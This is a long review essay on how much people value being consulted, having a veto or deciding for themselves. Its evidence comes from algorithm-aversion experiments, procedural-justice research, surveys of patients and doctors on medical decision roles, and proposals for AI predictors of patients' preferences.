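Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, tested how people trade control against results when they know what each option offers. They ran three experiments with about 210 people in each. Their abstract gives a total of 841, but the samples add up to 631. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether they would choose a human expert or an algorithm. The expert and the algorithm each offered either a good or a poor result, and each either gave the participant the final say or acted without them.

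Having the final say meant she could accept or refuse a recommendation. This veto resembles an approval prompt from a software agent, so these experiments address consultation more directly than most research on control. The table shows how much of the variation in people's preferences each feature explained, first for the algorithm and then for the human expert.

| Experiment | Results on offer | Explained by results | Explained by the final say |
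|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 21% or 3% return | 25.5%, 20.1% | 1.4%, 2.0% |
| Investment of a real £1 | 21% or 3% return | 24.8%, 21.4% | 0.5%, 0.0% (not significant) |
| Imagined dating service | 95% or 75% accurate match | 10.1%, 7.5% | 14.8%, 13.3% |

In the investments, people wanted the higher return and cared little about the final say, which had no detectable effect once the money was real. This is informative about *d*, because a veto over a £1 investment has little practical use. The veto did offer some protection, since participants had heard that they could lose money, but it still hardly affected their preferences. However, the better agent offered a return seven times as high, which may have hidden a small preference for control. The real sums were also tiny. A good return and a poor one differed by only 18p, and few people would feel that giving up the final say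 over £1 meant losing control of their finances.

The pattern was the opposite for dating, where having the final say mattered more to people than accuracy. The average rating was 5.55, clearly in favour of the algorithm, when only the algorithm let people have the final say, and 2.22, clearly in favour of the human expert, when only the expert did. When both or neither did, people slightly preferred the human.

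This doesn't prove that *d* is large in personal matters. A person knows things about her own taste in partners that a matchmaker doesn't, and even a 95 percent accurate service will sometimes pick someone she would never want to meet, so being able to refuse a match is valuable protection. Who does the choosing may also be part of the result, as with Scanlon's anniversary present. The dating experiment cannot separate these explanations, and all of its choices were hypothetical. It does show that a finding about control in one area of life may not carry over to another, even when the researchers, the wording and the rating scale are the same.

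Schaap and colleagues found no general aversion to algorithms in either investment experiment, and only a slight one in dating. They suggest no longer using "algorithm aversion" as the name for a general phenomenon. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found that people were more willing to delegate to AI. Together, these findings make it doubtful that people refuse better-performing AI mainly because it is a machine.

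### An algorithm that copies its user

In most of these experiments the AI did better by an external standard, such as money or accuracy. The flight assistant does better by its user's own standards, which it has learned from her past choices. Suraci, Cubitt and Starmer compare these two standards in an experiment described in *trust in interactions with ai systems*. Participants chose between lotteries and could delegate the choice to an algorithm. One algorithm always picked the lottery with the highest average payout. Another picked the lottery that the participant's earlier choices suggested she would pick herself, while avoiding clearly bad options.

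Most people were willing to delegate to the algorithm that maximised the payout, but noticeably fewer delegated to the one that imitated them. After a round that paid nothing, people were more likely to abandon the imitating algorithm, but not the maximising one. Dissatisfaction with the lotteries the imitating algorithm picked was not the main reason for the difference.

This result does not isolate *d* either. Participants may have thought that the payout maximiser would earn them more, or doubted that a few earlier choices could reveal their tastes. An algorithm that does what a person would have done anyway also gives her little reason to hand over the choice, except to save effort. But if the result holds for flights, the traveller might readily let software find her the cheapest fare and still hesitate to let it decide which flight she would like.

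## Being heard after the decision is made

People who hand over a decision may still want a say in it. Psychologists have studied this wish since the 1970s as part of *procedural justice*, which concerns how fair people think a decision process is, whatever the result. Most of their evidence is fairness ratings, which can't be used to put a price on *d*. But the evidence does cover voice, and the priced experiments provide very little information about that.

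The best-known test is an experiment by the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, reported in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). An experimenter set participants a goal for a piece of work. Some gave their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, and others afterwards, when nothing they said could change it. The rest had no chance to comment. People who spoke before the decision rated the process fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never got to speak.

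People who are heard only after the decision are the interesting group. Suppose the flight assistant buys a non-refundable ticket for the 9:40 and then asks the traveller what she thinks of it. Her answer comes too late to supply missing information or catch a mistake, so the question has no practical use, at least for this trip. If she still feels better treated than if the ticket had simply arrived, being asked must be the reason. The question isn't a sham, because it doesn't imply that she can change the booking.

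The comparison is imperfect. Late speakers may have doubted that the goal was final, or hoped that speaking up would earn them kinder treatment later. The gap between early and late speakers may also reflect more than influence, since asking for people's opinions after deciding can seem rude. And a person can rate a process as fairer without being willing to give up anything for it. A positive effect on fairness ratings therefore suggests that *d* is positive but gives little indication of its size.

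### Influence or standing

In 1975 John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued that people value voice because it gives them influence over the result. Lind and Tom Tyler later proposed that voice also shows people where they stand, because an authority that asks for someone's view treats her as a member of the group whose opinion counts. Influence explains why people prefer to speak before the decision. Standing, unlike influence, can explain why they would rather speak too late than not at all. The value of standing is close to what Scanlon calls the symbolic value of choice, except that a person can have it without choosing anything.

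Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke (2004), in *Group belongingness and procedural justice*, found support for the standing explanation. In two experiments, having or lacking a voice affected people's reactions more when their peers had included them in a group than when they had been left out, even though the exclusion was unrelated to the procedure they were judging. People who wanted a voice only to influence the result should want one just as much after being excluded.

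People might not need to say anything to have standing. *Action or opportunity* reports a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates in which the opportunity to speak predicted how fair they found the procedure, but whether they spoke did not. An invitation can show respect even if the person declines it and so has no influence on the decision. But some of the students may have kept quiet because they were already content, and an experiment with only 100 people could easily miss a modest benefit from speaking. If the result is right, an assistant could provide much of the benefit of voice with an open invitation to comment, which would take the traveller far less time than answering a question about every flight.

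The same distinction appears in research on performance appraisals, in which managers assess their staff. *Participation in the performance appraisal process and employee reactions* (Cawley, Keeping and Levy, 1998) combined 27 field studies and found a correlation of 0.61 between participation and employees' reactions, after correcting for measurement error. Taking part to be heard was more closely related to most of those reactions than taking part to change the appraisal. The studies were not experiments, however, so they support *d* less strongly than the correlation suggests. An employee who likes her manager will probably report both that he listened and that the appraisal went well. Questions about feeling heard may also be so similar to questions about satisfaction that a high correlation is almost guaranteed.

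If being heard matters because it gives people standing in a group, a machine may not be able to provide that standing. Few people care whether a booking program sees them as valued members. They may still care what the company or public body using the program thinks of them, and they may respond to a polite question out of habit.

### When an algorithm decides

*Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which Americans read about a man called John Smith who lost a legal decision. Either a human or an algorithm made the decision, with or without a hearing where John could present his case. At the algorithm's hearing, he spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words for the algorithm to consider. Chen and colleagues described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent so that readers would not assume the algorithm was worse.

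The first experiment, with 1,710 people, covered decisions about bail, a manslaughter sentence, and a camera refund. A hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale, and the effect did not differ significantly between the three cases. The second experiment tested the bail case alone on 5,086 people and found an increase of 0.29 points. The table shows the average ratings from the bail experiment.

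| Who decides on bail | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

So being heard raises perceived fairness when a machine decides, too. But people still rated an algorithm with a hearing as less fair than a human judge without one. In both experiments, a hearing raised the algorithm's rating less than the judge's, although neither difference was statistically significant.

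These experiments don't show that people value being heard when it can't affect the decision. The hearing took place before the decision and let the decision-maker assess John's credibility and emotions, so it could have changed the ruling. The participants were also judging how someone else was treated.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tried to separate the two explanations in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems differed at random in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 percent), and whether they offered features such as an appeal, in which a human would look again at a rejected application.

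| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 points |
| AI screens and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| Appeal to a human after a rejection | 15.6 points |
| Option to ask for a human from the start | 12.9 points |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
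| Independent audit for bias | 6.8 points |

The appeal gives the clearest test. Suppose 100 qualified people apply and appeals correct half of all wrongful rejections. Appeals then overturn five rejections at an error rate of 10 percent and fifteen at 30 percent. If applicants wanted an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, its effect on their choices should have about tripled, from roughly 8 points to roughly 23. It hardly changed, and Wang and colleagues could rule out a change of more than 3 points in either direction.

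This is evidence against the view that people want an appeal only to correct errors, but it is weaker evidence that they want one for its own sake. Wang and colleagues point out that applicants may trust appeals less when a system makes many mistakes, or may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system makes fewer mistakes than its stated error rate suggests. Either belief could cancel out the extra practical value of an appeal in a bad system.

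Another possible explanation is that people simply counted the attractive features of each system. Judging by the payment rates, the whole survey took about five minutes, which left little time to work out how an appeal interacts with an error rate. An exploratory result fits this explanation. When the AI only makes suggestions, the human can see the applications it would reject, but when it screens applicants first, the human never sees those applications. The advantage of suggestions should therefore have grown as the AI made more mistakes, but it did not. Participants noticed the error rates, since they strongly preferred lower ones, but they may never have combined them with the other features.

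An appeal offers more than a chance to be heard, because it can reverse the decision. The job seekers' choices were also hypothetical, and the appeal required nothing of them, whereas a real one takes time and may fail.

Yurrita and colleagues (2023), whose study Wang and colleagues review, found something similar in a lending scenario. People valued being able to contest an algorithm's decision, but adding a human supervisor did not affect how fair they found the decision. A supervisor may improve decisions without giving the borrower anything to do or anybody to talk to.

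### Speaking up and losing anyway

Studies usually find that voice makes a bad result easier to accept. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologist Robert Folger found that voice reduced people's sense of injustice even when it did not improve their results. Later research, which Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld reviewed in 1996, found that fair procedures matter most to people who get a bad result. But a person who has argued her case and lost can end up angrier than if nobody had asked her. Folger called this the *frustration effect*, and it seems to be an exception.

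*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) provides a hint. The researchers asked 181 people to vote on three proposals about work, such as a $30 minimum wage. About half had previously spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and their opinions on these subjects. About half of those interviewed, and about half of the rest, used an interactive display that showed where other participants stood and played recordings of their reasons. The researchers then told everyone that the group had decided against them. They had fixed this result in advance, so neither the interviews nor the votes could affect it.

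People who had done the interview felt more heard, by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. But the interview did not significantly increase their trust in the decision or their willingness to go along with it. A researcher who measures only whether people feel heard, or only whether they accept the result, may therefore get a misleading picture of what voice achieves.

The possible frustration effect is that the display raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations among people who had not done the interview, but by only about 0.18 among those who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewed participants may have felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing. This is plausible, but they recruited the two groups separately, a week apart, and people who return for a second session may differ from people who come once. The interviewed group showed a smaller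 gain in trust rather than a loss, and the interview did not clearly make anyone angrier.

Follow-up conversations with 22 participants suggest that people partly judge whether they had a voice by whether they won. One participant reasoned that a favourable vote would mean the others had listened, and expected not to feel heard after an unfavourable one. This makes ratings of "feeling heard" a poor measure of *d*. Another participant, who had not seen the display, correctly suspected that the process was rigged, but most people in an experiment or a workplace have no way to check such a suspicion.

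### Asking for show

Those participants took part in a sham consultation without knowing it. Organisational psychologists call the workplace version *pseudo voice*, in which a manager invites opinions but does not intend to consider them. Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel (2012) studied it by surveying 137 employees and 14 managers at a Dutch healthcare organisation. Employees who believed that their manager was only pretending to listen were more likely to stop giving their opinion, according to *Perceptions of pseudovoice* on the Leiden Psychology Blog.

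A single survey cannot show that the pretence caused employees to stay silent, because those who had already given up on their manager might be quicker to suspect him of pretending. Still, the result doesn't fit well with the idea that people speak up simply because they enjoy expressing themselves, since they would then have little reason to stop when the manager wasn't listening.

According to de Vries, managers' answers showed that they disregarded their employees' views more often than the employees suspected. Some employees were presumably enjoying the benefits of voice while their manager ignored them. People seem to respond to the belief that somebody is considering their view, even if that belief is false. We therefore cannot use fairness ratings to tell a good consultation from a well-disguised sham, and a machine that asks for people's views and ignores them could still be rated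 as fair.

It also helps to explain why Lind, Kanfer and Earley's late speakers did not react like the disillusioned Dutch employees, although neither group could change anything. The late speakers knew they had no influence but could still believe that the experimenter wanted to hear from them. An employee who sees through pseudo voice learns that her manager did not want her opinion and only pretended to. Being heard can apparently matter to people even when they have no influence, but perhaps only while they believe that someone is taking their view seriously. No experiment has varied honesty and influence separately to test this, so the deceit may do more harm than the lack of consideration.

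*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people need a credible review of decisions made with AI, with an impartial reviewer, a timetable and a remedy, and that if appeals lack these, the public learns to see the process as a performance. The argument is reasonable, but the experiments on algorithms have not tested it. The hearing in Chen and colleagues' experiment could affect the ruling, and Wang and colleagues did not tell their job seekers how often appeals succeeded. An experiment closer to Lind, Kanfer and Earley's would have an algorithm make a final decision about the participants themselves, then invite some of them to comment after telling them truthfully that the decision would stand.

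## Patients who want to be asked but not to decide

Many people want their doctor to ask for their opinion and then make the decision. In the terms used so far, they want a voice but not the decision right. The stakes are much higher in medicine than in the lottery experiments, and the doctor usually knows more than the patient about which treatment will work.

### A survey of American adults

The main evidence is a 2005 study by Wendy Levinson and colleagues, based on 2002 interviews with a representative sample of 2,765 English-speaking American adults. People said how far they agreed with three statements, the General Social Survey items *docaskme*, *docdecid* and *docrely*.

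| Statement | Agreed | Agreed strongly | Disagreed strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I prefer that my doctor offers me choices and asks my opinion" | 96% | 72% | 1% |
| "I prefer to leave decisions about my medical care up to my doctor" | 52% | 14% | 20% |
| Prefers to rely on the doctor's knowledge rather than find out about the condition alone | 44% | 15% | 26% |

Only 113 people did not agree with the first statement, so of the 1,444 who would leave decisions to the doctor, at least 1,331 (48 percent of the whole sample) also wanted the doctor to ask them.

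People felt much more strongly about being asked than about who decides. Almost three-quarters strongly agreed with the statement about being offered choices and asked for their opinion, while most answers about who should decide fell somewhere in the middle of the scale. But offering choices is close to handing over the decision, while asking for an opinion is not, and someone who wanted only one of these would probably still have agreed with the combined statement. People also tend to agree with statements that an interviewer reads to them, which could have raised all three figures.

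Like other surveys, this one can't show that patients value being asked for its own sake, because they may expect better treatment from a doctor who asks. It does show that people distinguish between levels of involvement, since many who would leave the decision to the doctor still want to be asked for their opinion.

Women were more likely than men to want an active role in decisions, and Black and Hispanic respondents were more likely to prefer that doctors decide, according to *Patient preferences for participating in clinical decisionmaking vary*, a US health agency's summary of the study. The wish for an active role increased with age until 45 and then declined. It was also more common among healthier and more educated people, who may expect to contribute more to the decision.

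People who are ill seem more willing to let the doctor decide. According to *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries*, Neeraj Arora and Colleen McHorney found that 69 percent of about 2,000 Americans with chronic conditions agreed with the statement about leaving decisions to the doctor. *Association of Preferences for Participation in Decision-making With Care Satisfaction* (Ruhnke, Tak and Meltzer, 2020) found that 71 percent of 13,902 hospital patients in Chicago agreed. The comparison with Levinson's 52 percent is rough, because the Chicago patients were older and less educated than the general public and chose from four answers rather than six. Still, a very sick person may have less energy for a decision and more to fear from getting it wrong, and both make being asked more of a burden.

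The Chicago study may also help explain why some patients want to decide. Among those who definitely disagreed with leaving decisions to the doctor, 7.9 percent later said they had no confidence and trust in the doctors who treated them, compared with 3.9 percent of those who definitely agreed. Researchers recorded the preference soon after admission, so the care during that stay is unlikely to have caused it. Ruhnke and colleagues think that people who want to take part expect more of their doctors, but they also suggest that bad care in the past could have made patients both more eager to decide and harder to please. If so, some patients want the right to decide as protection against mistakes, which is not part of *d*. But distrust cannot be the whole explanation, since more than nine in ten of the patients who most wanted to decide trusted their doctors at least sometimes.

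### Five possible roles

Many medical studies use the Control Preferences Scale, which asks patients to choose among five roles instead of agreeing or disagreeing with a statement.

| Role | Who makes the decision | Usual grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The patient, with little or no input from the doctor | Active |
| 2 | The patient, after considering the doctor's opinion | Active |
| 3 | The patient and the doctor together | Shared |
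| 4 | The doctor, after considering the patient's opinion | Passive |
| 5 | The doctor, with little or no input from the patient | Passive |

In role 4, the patient gives an opinion but the doctor decides. In role 5, the patient has little or no say. Researchers often combine the two roles, so a patient who wants to be heard before the doctor decides is counted with one who would rather not discuss it.

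Patients appear much less willing to delegate on the scale than in Levinson's survey. *The Treatment Decision-making Preferences of Patients with Prostate Cancer Should Be Recorded* (Ihrig, Maatouk and colleagues, 2020) combined four surveys of 7,169 patients, of whom 62 percent preferred a shared role, 32 percent an active one and only 5.5 percent a passive one. By contrast, *Who wants to be involved in health care decisions?* reports that in surveys of the public, 66 percent in England and 70 percent in Sweden wanted a health professional to make decisions about their treatment. Only 13 and 10 percent, respectively, wanted to decide without relying on one.

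Some of this gap must come from differences between the people in the studies, but the wording probably matters too. A person who agrees that she would "leave decisions" to her doctor may mean that she doesn't want to decide alone. If "together" is one of the possible answers, she can choose that instead. So we can't conclude from Levinson's 52 percent that half of Americans want no part in the final decision.

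*Patient preferences for shared decisions* (Chewning, Bylund and colleagues, 2012), the most systematic review, covers 115 studies published between 1980 and 2007. In 63 percent of them, most patients preferred to share decisions with their doctors. This preference became more common over that period. A fixed psychological need for control would not explain the increase, so the preference comes at least partly from what people have come to expect of medicine.

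Preferences also vary between illnesses. In one British study, 80 percent of patients with colorectal cancer wanted a passive role, compared with 61 percent of those with breast cancer and 47 percent of those with gynaecological cancers. Brom, Hopmans and colleagues (2014) report these figures in *Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, a review of 44 papers. Most of the studies used the Control Preferences Scale, and on average 60 percent of patients had the role they wanted. Among the rest, those who wanted more involvement outnumbered those who wanted less in 36 groups of patients, while the reverse was true in nine.

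Brom and colleagues also found that, on average, 53 percent of patients got the role they wanted in studies that recorded their wishes before the decision, compared with 63 percent in studies that recorded them afterwards. The patients and illnesses differed between the two groups of studies, which could explain the gap, but people may also adjust their wishes to fit what happened. For example, a patient who recovers after her doctor decided for her may come to believe that she always wanted it that way.

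*Are elderly people with co-morbidities involved adequately in medical decision making* surveyed 153 older hospital patients with several illnesses. The most common preference, at 33 percent, was for the doctor to decide after considering the patient's opinion (role 4), but the most common experience, at 28 percent, was not being asked for it (role 5). Combining the two roles into one "passive" group would have made many of these patients appear to have what they wanted.

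### What the doctor knows best

"The doctor knows best" can mean that the doctor knows how well each treatment works, or that the doctor knows which one would suit the patient. Suppose a woman with a narrowed artery could have an operation or take tablets for the rest of her life. Her doctor can work out how narrow the artery is and how likely each treatment is to prevent a heart attack, but may have little idea how she feels about a month of recovery compared with years of side effects.

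Deber, Kraetschmer and Irvine (1996), in *What Role Do Patients Wish to Play in Treatment Decision Making?*, distinguish *problem solving*, which means finding the one right answer, from *decision making*, which means selecting the most desirable set of outcomes. They hypothesized that most patients want the doctor to take responsibility for solving the problem, but that many want to be involved in choosing among outcomes. On this view, patients who seem not to want to take part may only be declining to do the doctor's technical work. A statement about "decisions about my medical care" does not distinguish between the two tasks.

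The distinction limits what we can learn from medical surveys about a machine that knows best. As defined at the start, such a machine knows which option meets the person's own standards, so it has completed both tasks. The 96 percent who wanted to be asked were thinking of ordinary doctors, few of whom have done both. A patient therefore has a good practical reason to want her doctor to ask about her priorities, and she would lose that reason if the doctor already knew them, or if software could predict which treatment she would choose.

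Patients who are willing to leave decisions to a doctor may not be willing to leave them to software. A patient may defer to her doctor because he has trained for years, has examined her and will have to answer for his mistakes. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's participants were more willing to delegate to an AI than to another person, but the tasks were hiring and forecasting, and the other person did not have a doctor's standing.

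Zizzo, Bell and colleagues (2016), in *Examining chronic care patient preferences for involvement in health-care decision making*, surveyed 65 patients with Parkinson's disease at one clinic and interviewed 20 of them. Some wanted to make the final decision themselves, some to share it and some to delegate it to their doctor. But those who would delegate said that the doctor would still need their consent. One patient trusted his doctor enough to give him the benefit of the doubt even about electrodes in the brain, yet assumed that he would not be given a treatment he refused.

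All 20 patients wanted to know their options and take part in discussing them. In the survey, the average score was 88 out of 100 for wanting information and 63 for wanting to make decisions. The patients were at an early stage of the disease and attended a clinic that already tries to organise care around their wishes, and more than a third had postgraduate degrees, so other patients may be less interested.

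The same patients wanted different amounts of control over different problems. The survey described several situations and scored how much say they wanted in each, with higher scores meaning more. The average was 4.4 for routine treatment of Parkinson's, 4.9 when the disease had progressed, and 6.7 when it was causing emotional distress. Deber and colleagues' distinction may explain this, since adjusting a routine prescription is mostly a technical problem, while dealing with distress depends more on how a person wants to live. Or patients may think they understand their own moods better than their doctors do.

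When asked in general terms, 57 percent of the patients agreed that they would want the doctor to take greater control as an illness got worse. But in the Parkinson's examples, the patients wanted more say as the symptoms got worse. A general question about control may therefore be a poor guide to what a patient will want for a particular decision.

### When the doctor decides alone

Kehl, Landrum and colleagues (2015), in *Association of Actual and Preferred Decision Roles With Patient-Reported Quality of Care*, found that patients who said they wanted the doctor to decide were not satisfied when that happened, which suggests that the preference may not have been sincere. The researchers surveyed 5,315 Americans with lung or colorectal cancer three to six months after diagnosis. Patients used the Control Preferences Scale to report the role they generally preferred and the role they had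 actually played in decisions about surgery, chemotherapy and radiation. They also rated the quality of each treatment.

Only 6 percent of patients preferred the doctor to control decisions, but doctors controlled 17 percent of them. The table shows how often patients rated their care "excellent", adjusted for differences such as age, income, health and cancer stage.

| Role the patient preferred | Patient had controlled the decision | Shared decision | Doctor had controlled the decision |
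|---|---|---|---|
| Patient controls | 68.0% | 67.2% | 59.7% |
| Shared | 68.6% | 70.2% | 60.2% |
| Doctor controls | 65.0% | 74.8% | 56.8% |

Patients gave lower ratings when the doctor had controlled the decision, whatever role they had said they preferred. Among patients who wanted the doctor in control, ratings were 18 points lower for doctor-controlled decisions than for shared ones. This was the largest gap of any group, but the group covered only 491 of the 8,191 treatments, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

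Controlling the decision did not raise the ratings. Across the whole sample, 68.4 percent of ratings were "excellent" when patients had made the decision themselves and 69.5 percent when they had shared it. Patients seem to have minded being left out much more than not being in charge.

Kehl and colleagues conclude that doctors should try to involve everyone, including patients who say they would rather not be involved. This may be good advice, but there is a simpler explanation for the result. The "doctor controls" group combines roles 4 and 5. Suppose a patient wanted her doctor to decide after hearing her opinion, and he decided without asking. She would count as having the role she preferred, even though she wanted to be asked. A few such patients could have produced much of the gap in the last row. Comparing roles 4 and 5 directly would have tested how much being asked matters to people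 who don't want to decide.

Patients' opinions of their care could also have affected how they remembered the decision, because they reported both in the same survey, sometimes months after deciding. Patients whose operations went badly may be more likely than those recovering well to remember the operation as the surgeon's idea rather than a shared decision. The analysis adjusted for patients' health before diagnosis, but not for how well the treatment had worked. Good doctors may also be better at both treating patients and talking to them, in which case involving patients more would not make a bad doctor better at treating them.

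Another problem with the patients' ratings of doctors' communication is that they covered things like whether the doctor listened carefully and gave enough information. Doctors who had controlled the decision were less likely to get top marks, but in a commentary described in *Most cancer patients prefer shared decision making*, Sarah Hawley and Reshma Jagsi point out that these are the things most likely to be missing when a decision isn't shared. They find the result for quality of care more compelling.

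The ratings also do not show whether involvement improves the decision itself. Attempts to increase involvement do not always achieve much. *Effects of a shared decision making intervention for older adults* compares 105 older patients with several chronic conditions who received usual care with 108 who took part in a programme to encourage shared decisions. Among patients who reported both the role they wanted and the role they had, the two matched for 58 percent of the usual-care group and 49 percent of the programme group. The difference was not significant. Patients in both groups felt little conflict about their decisions, so there may not have been much to improve.

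### Parents who had to choose

Sometimes being asked to decide makes people feel worse. In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) studied parents whose newborns had died after a decision to limit life support. In the American hospitals the parents had made this decision, while in the French ones the doctors had made it and assumed the parents' consent. Doctors in both countries generally regard stopping treatment as the better option in such cases, because the few babies who survive are usually severely impaired.

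The researchers selected 19 interviews, nine American and ten French, from a larger study of intensive care for newborns. They had contacted the parents two to three months after their baby's death. Interviewers began with broad questions about the experience and asked directly about the decision only if the parents did not bring it up.

The American parents often expressed guilt, and the French parents never did. One American mother felt that she had "played a part in an execution". Another kept wondering whether her son would still be alive if she had not agreed to remove the ventilator. A French mother said she had no regrets about the decision because she had not made it. The French parents generally seemed to be coping better, and many of them took comfort in thinking that the doctors had spared their child further suffering.

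But some of the French parents also wanted a part in the decision. One preferred that the doctors decide but thought they shouldn't be the only people to say when to stop. Another was upset that she had no part in the decision, although she approved of doctors sparing mothers distress by not asking them to choose. The American parents were torn too. The mother who regretted agreeing to remove the ventilator also complained that the staff never asked her before operating on her baby. Parents in both countries wanted to know what was happening and what the options were. Many of them seem to have wanted something close to role 4, in which the doctors listen to the parents and then take responsibility.

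Nineteen interviews cannot show that making the decision caused the guilt, because the countries also differed in other ways. French doctors told parents less about the alternatives, which may have made the outcome seem more certain. American parents' medical teams changed often. People in the two countries may also differ in how much they trust doctors or how they talk about grief to a stranger. The American parents had less power than they believed, since doctors often offered to withdraw care only when a baby was already likely to die.

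To remove these differences, Botti and colleagues ran three experiments with students at Cornell University. In the first, 177 students imagined being the parents of Julie, a premature baby on a ventilator. She would die if treatment stopped. If it continued, she had a 40 percent chance of dying and a 60 percent chance of surviving but being unable to speak or walk. Some students chose what to do. Others read that the doctors had explained both options and decided to stop treatment. The rest read only that the doctors had decided to stop.

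Of the students who chose, 71 percent stopped the treatment. The main analysis leaves out those who continued it, so that everyone in the comparison faced the same outcome. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 to 9.

| | Parents chose | Doctors decided and explained both options | Doctors decided and explained only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotions | 7.35 | 6.61 | 7.53 |
| Confidence that the decision was best | 6.77 | 5.59 | 5.39 |
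| Liked having this role | 1.60 | 6.54 | 5.77 |
| Would rather have had the other role | 2.74 | 4.76 | 4.48 |

Students who chose felt worse than students whose doctors decided and explained both options, even though those who chose were more confident that the decision was right. So doubt about the decision is unlikely to explain their distress. Botti and colleagues attribute the distress to feeling responsible for causing the death.

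Students felt better when the doctors decided than when they had to choose themselves, but only if the doctors explained both options. Without that explanation, they felt as bad as those who had to choose. In this experiment, information mattered at least as much as who decided, and students benefited from it even without any influence on the decision. But the two descriptions also differed in other ways. The shorter one did not mention that Julie might die even with treatment.

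The bottom two rows seem to contradict each other. Students hated having to choose, but they were even less keen to let the doctors choose for them. Students who had been spared the choice were fairly happy about it, yet they were more willing to switch than those who had to choose. Botti and colleagues suggest that people feel a moral duty to decide for their child but also want to avoid the pain of doing so. This looks like a positive *d* outweighed by a lot of worry, or the reverse, depending on which answer one trusts. Wanting to keep a choice is evidently different from feeling better for having made it, so a measure of one can be a poor guide to the other.

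In the second experiment, with 146 students, the doctors continued Julie's treatment instead of stopping it. Students who made the choice themselves still felt worse, averaging 6.97 for negative emotions against 6.25 for those whose doctors decided. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the choosers had stopped the treatment and so imagined Julie's death, while the other group imagined that she might live. Only the 34 choosers who continued treatment faced the same situation as that group.

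The third experiment suggests a way to make the choice easier. For half of the 145 students, the doctors added that in their opinion there was nothing to do but withdraw treatment. Without this sentence, students who chose felt worse than those whose doctors decided (7.42 against 6.40). The difference disappeared when the sentence was included (6.81 against 6.89). This was partly because choosers felt better, which fits the idea that a firm recommendation relieves them of some responsibility. But almost half of the change came from the other students feeling worse, perhaps because the extra sentence made the situation sound more hopeless.

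A doctor who recommends one treatment and waits for the parents' agreement acts much like the flight assistant that proposes the 9:40 and waits for a yes. The parents keep a veto but no longer have to work out the answer. However, the recommendation did not make students willing to give up the choice. Distressed parents are also easily swayed, so their agreement may reflect little more than the doctor's opinion.

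Letting parents choose whether to make the decision themselves might seem kinder. In an earlier study by Barbara Kahn and Jonathan Baron, people were willing to hand hypothetical treatment choices to doctors, unlike the Cornell students who had already chosen. Botti and colleagues point out that handing over a choice is itself a decision, whereas having a doctor impose one leaves a person with no power. Having that power may make delegation more acceptable, but it could also bring back some of the guilt, because a parent who lets the doctors decide can still wonder afterwards whether she should have.

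## Predicting what a patient would choose

A doctor asks a patient what she wants partly because he doesn't know. Medical ethicists have proposed software that would predict a patient's choice fairly accurately. They intend it for patients who can no longer answer, for instance after a severe stroke, and not as a replacement for asking those who can. But the proposals have started a debate about whether a correct prediction can substitute for a person's own answer.

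When a patient cannot decide, many countries expect a relative to make the decision the patient would have made, which is called *substituted judgment*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the relative's decision ought to match it. Software can help only with the factual question.

### Predicting from averages or from a person's own words

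Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed the *patient preference predictor* in 2014. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, researchers would survey many people about their age, education, religion, health and values, and about the treatments they would want in various hypothetical situations. They would then fit a statistical model relating these characteristics to treatment preferences. Doctors could enter an unconscious patient's characteristics to estimate the probability that she would want a given treatment.

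Critics objected that such a model treats a patient as an average member of her group. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* by proposing a version that learns from the individual. They would *fine-tune* a language model, which means training it further on a smaller collection of text, in this case by or about the patient. The collection could include emails, social media posts, health records, and questionnaires she filled in while well. Developers could give the medical material more weight by repeating it more often during training. If there were too little text, relatives could answer questions about her.

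Earp and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The first kind of predictor might predict that most young women with her background would not want it, while the personalized kind might predict from her own writing that she would. The personalized predictor would also estimate how sure she would be and how she would want others to make the decision, including how much say her family should have.

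*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has yet completed and formally tested a full version. But researchers have tested simpler predictors.

### How often the predictions are right

Relatives' predictions of what a patient would choose are a low standard to beat. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed studies that compared relatives' predictions with patients' own answers, mostly about hypothetical illnesses. The relatives were wrong about 32 percent of the time. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues report in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022) that relatives are right 54 to 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. They also report that talking about the patient's wishes beforehand does not improve relatives' accuracy and that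 doctors are even less accurate.

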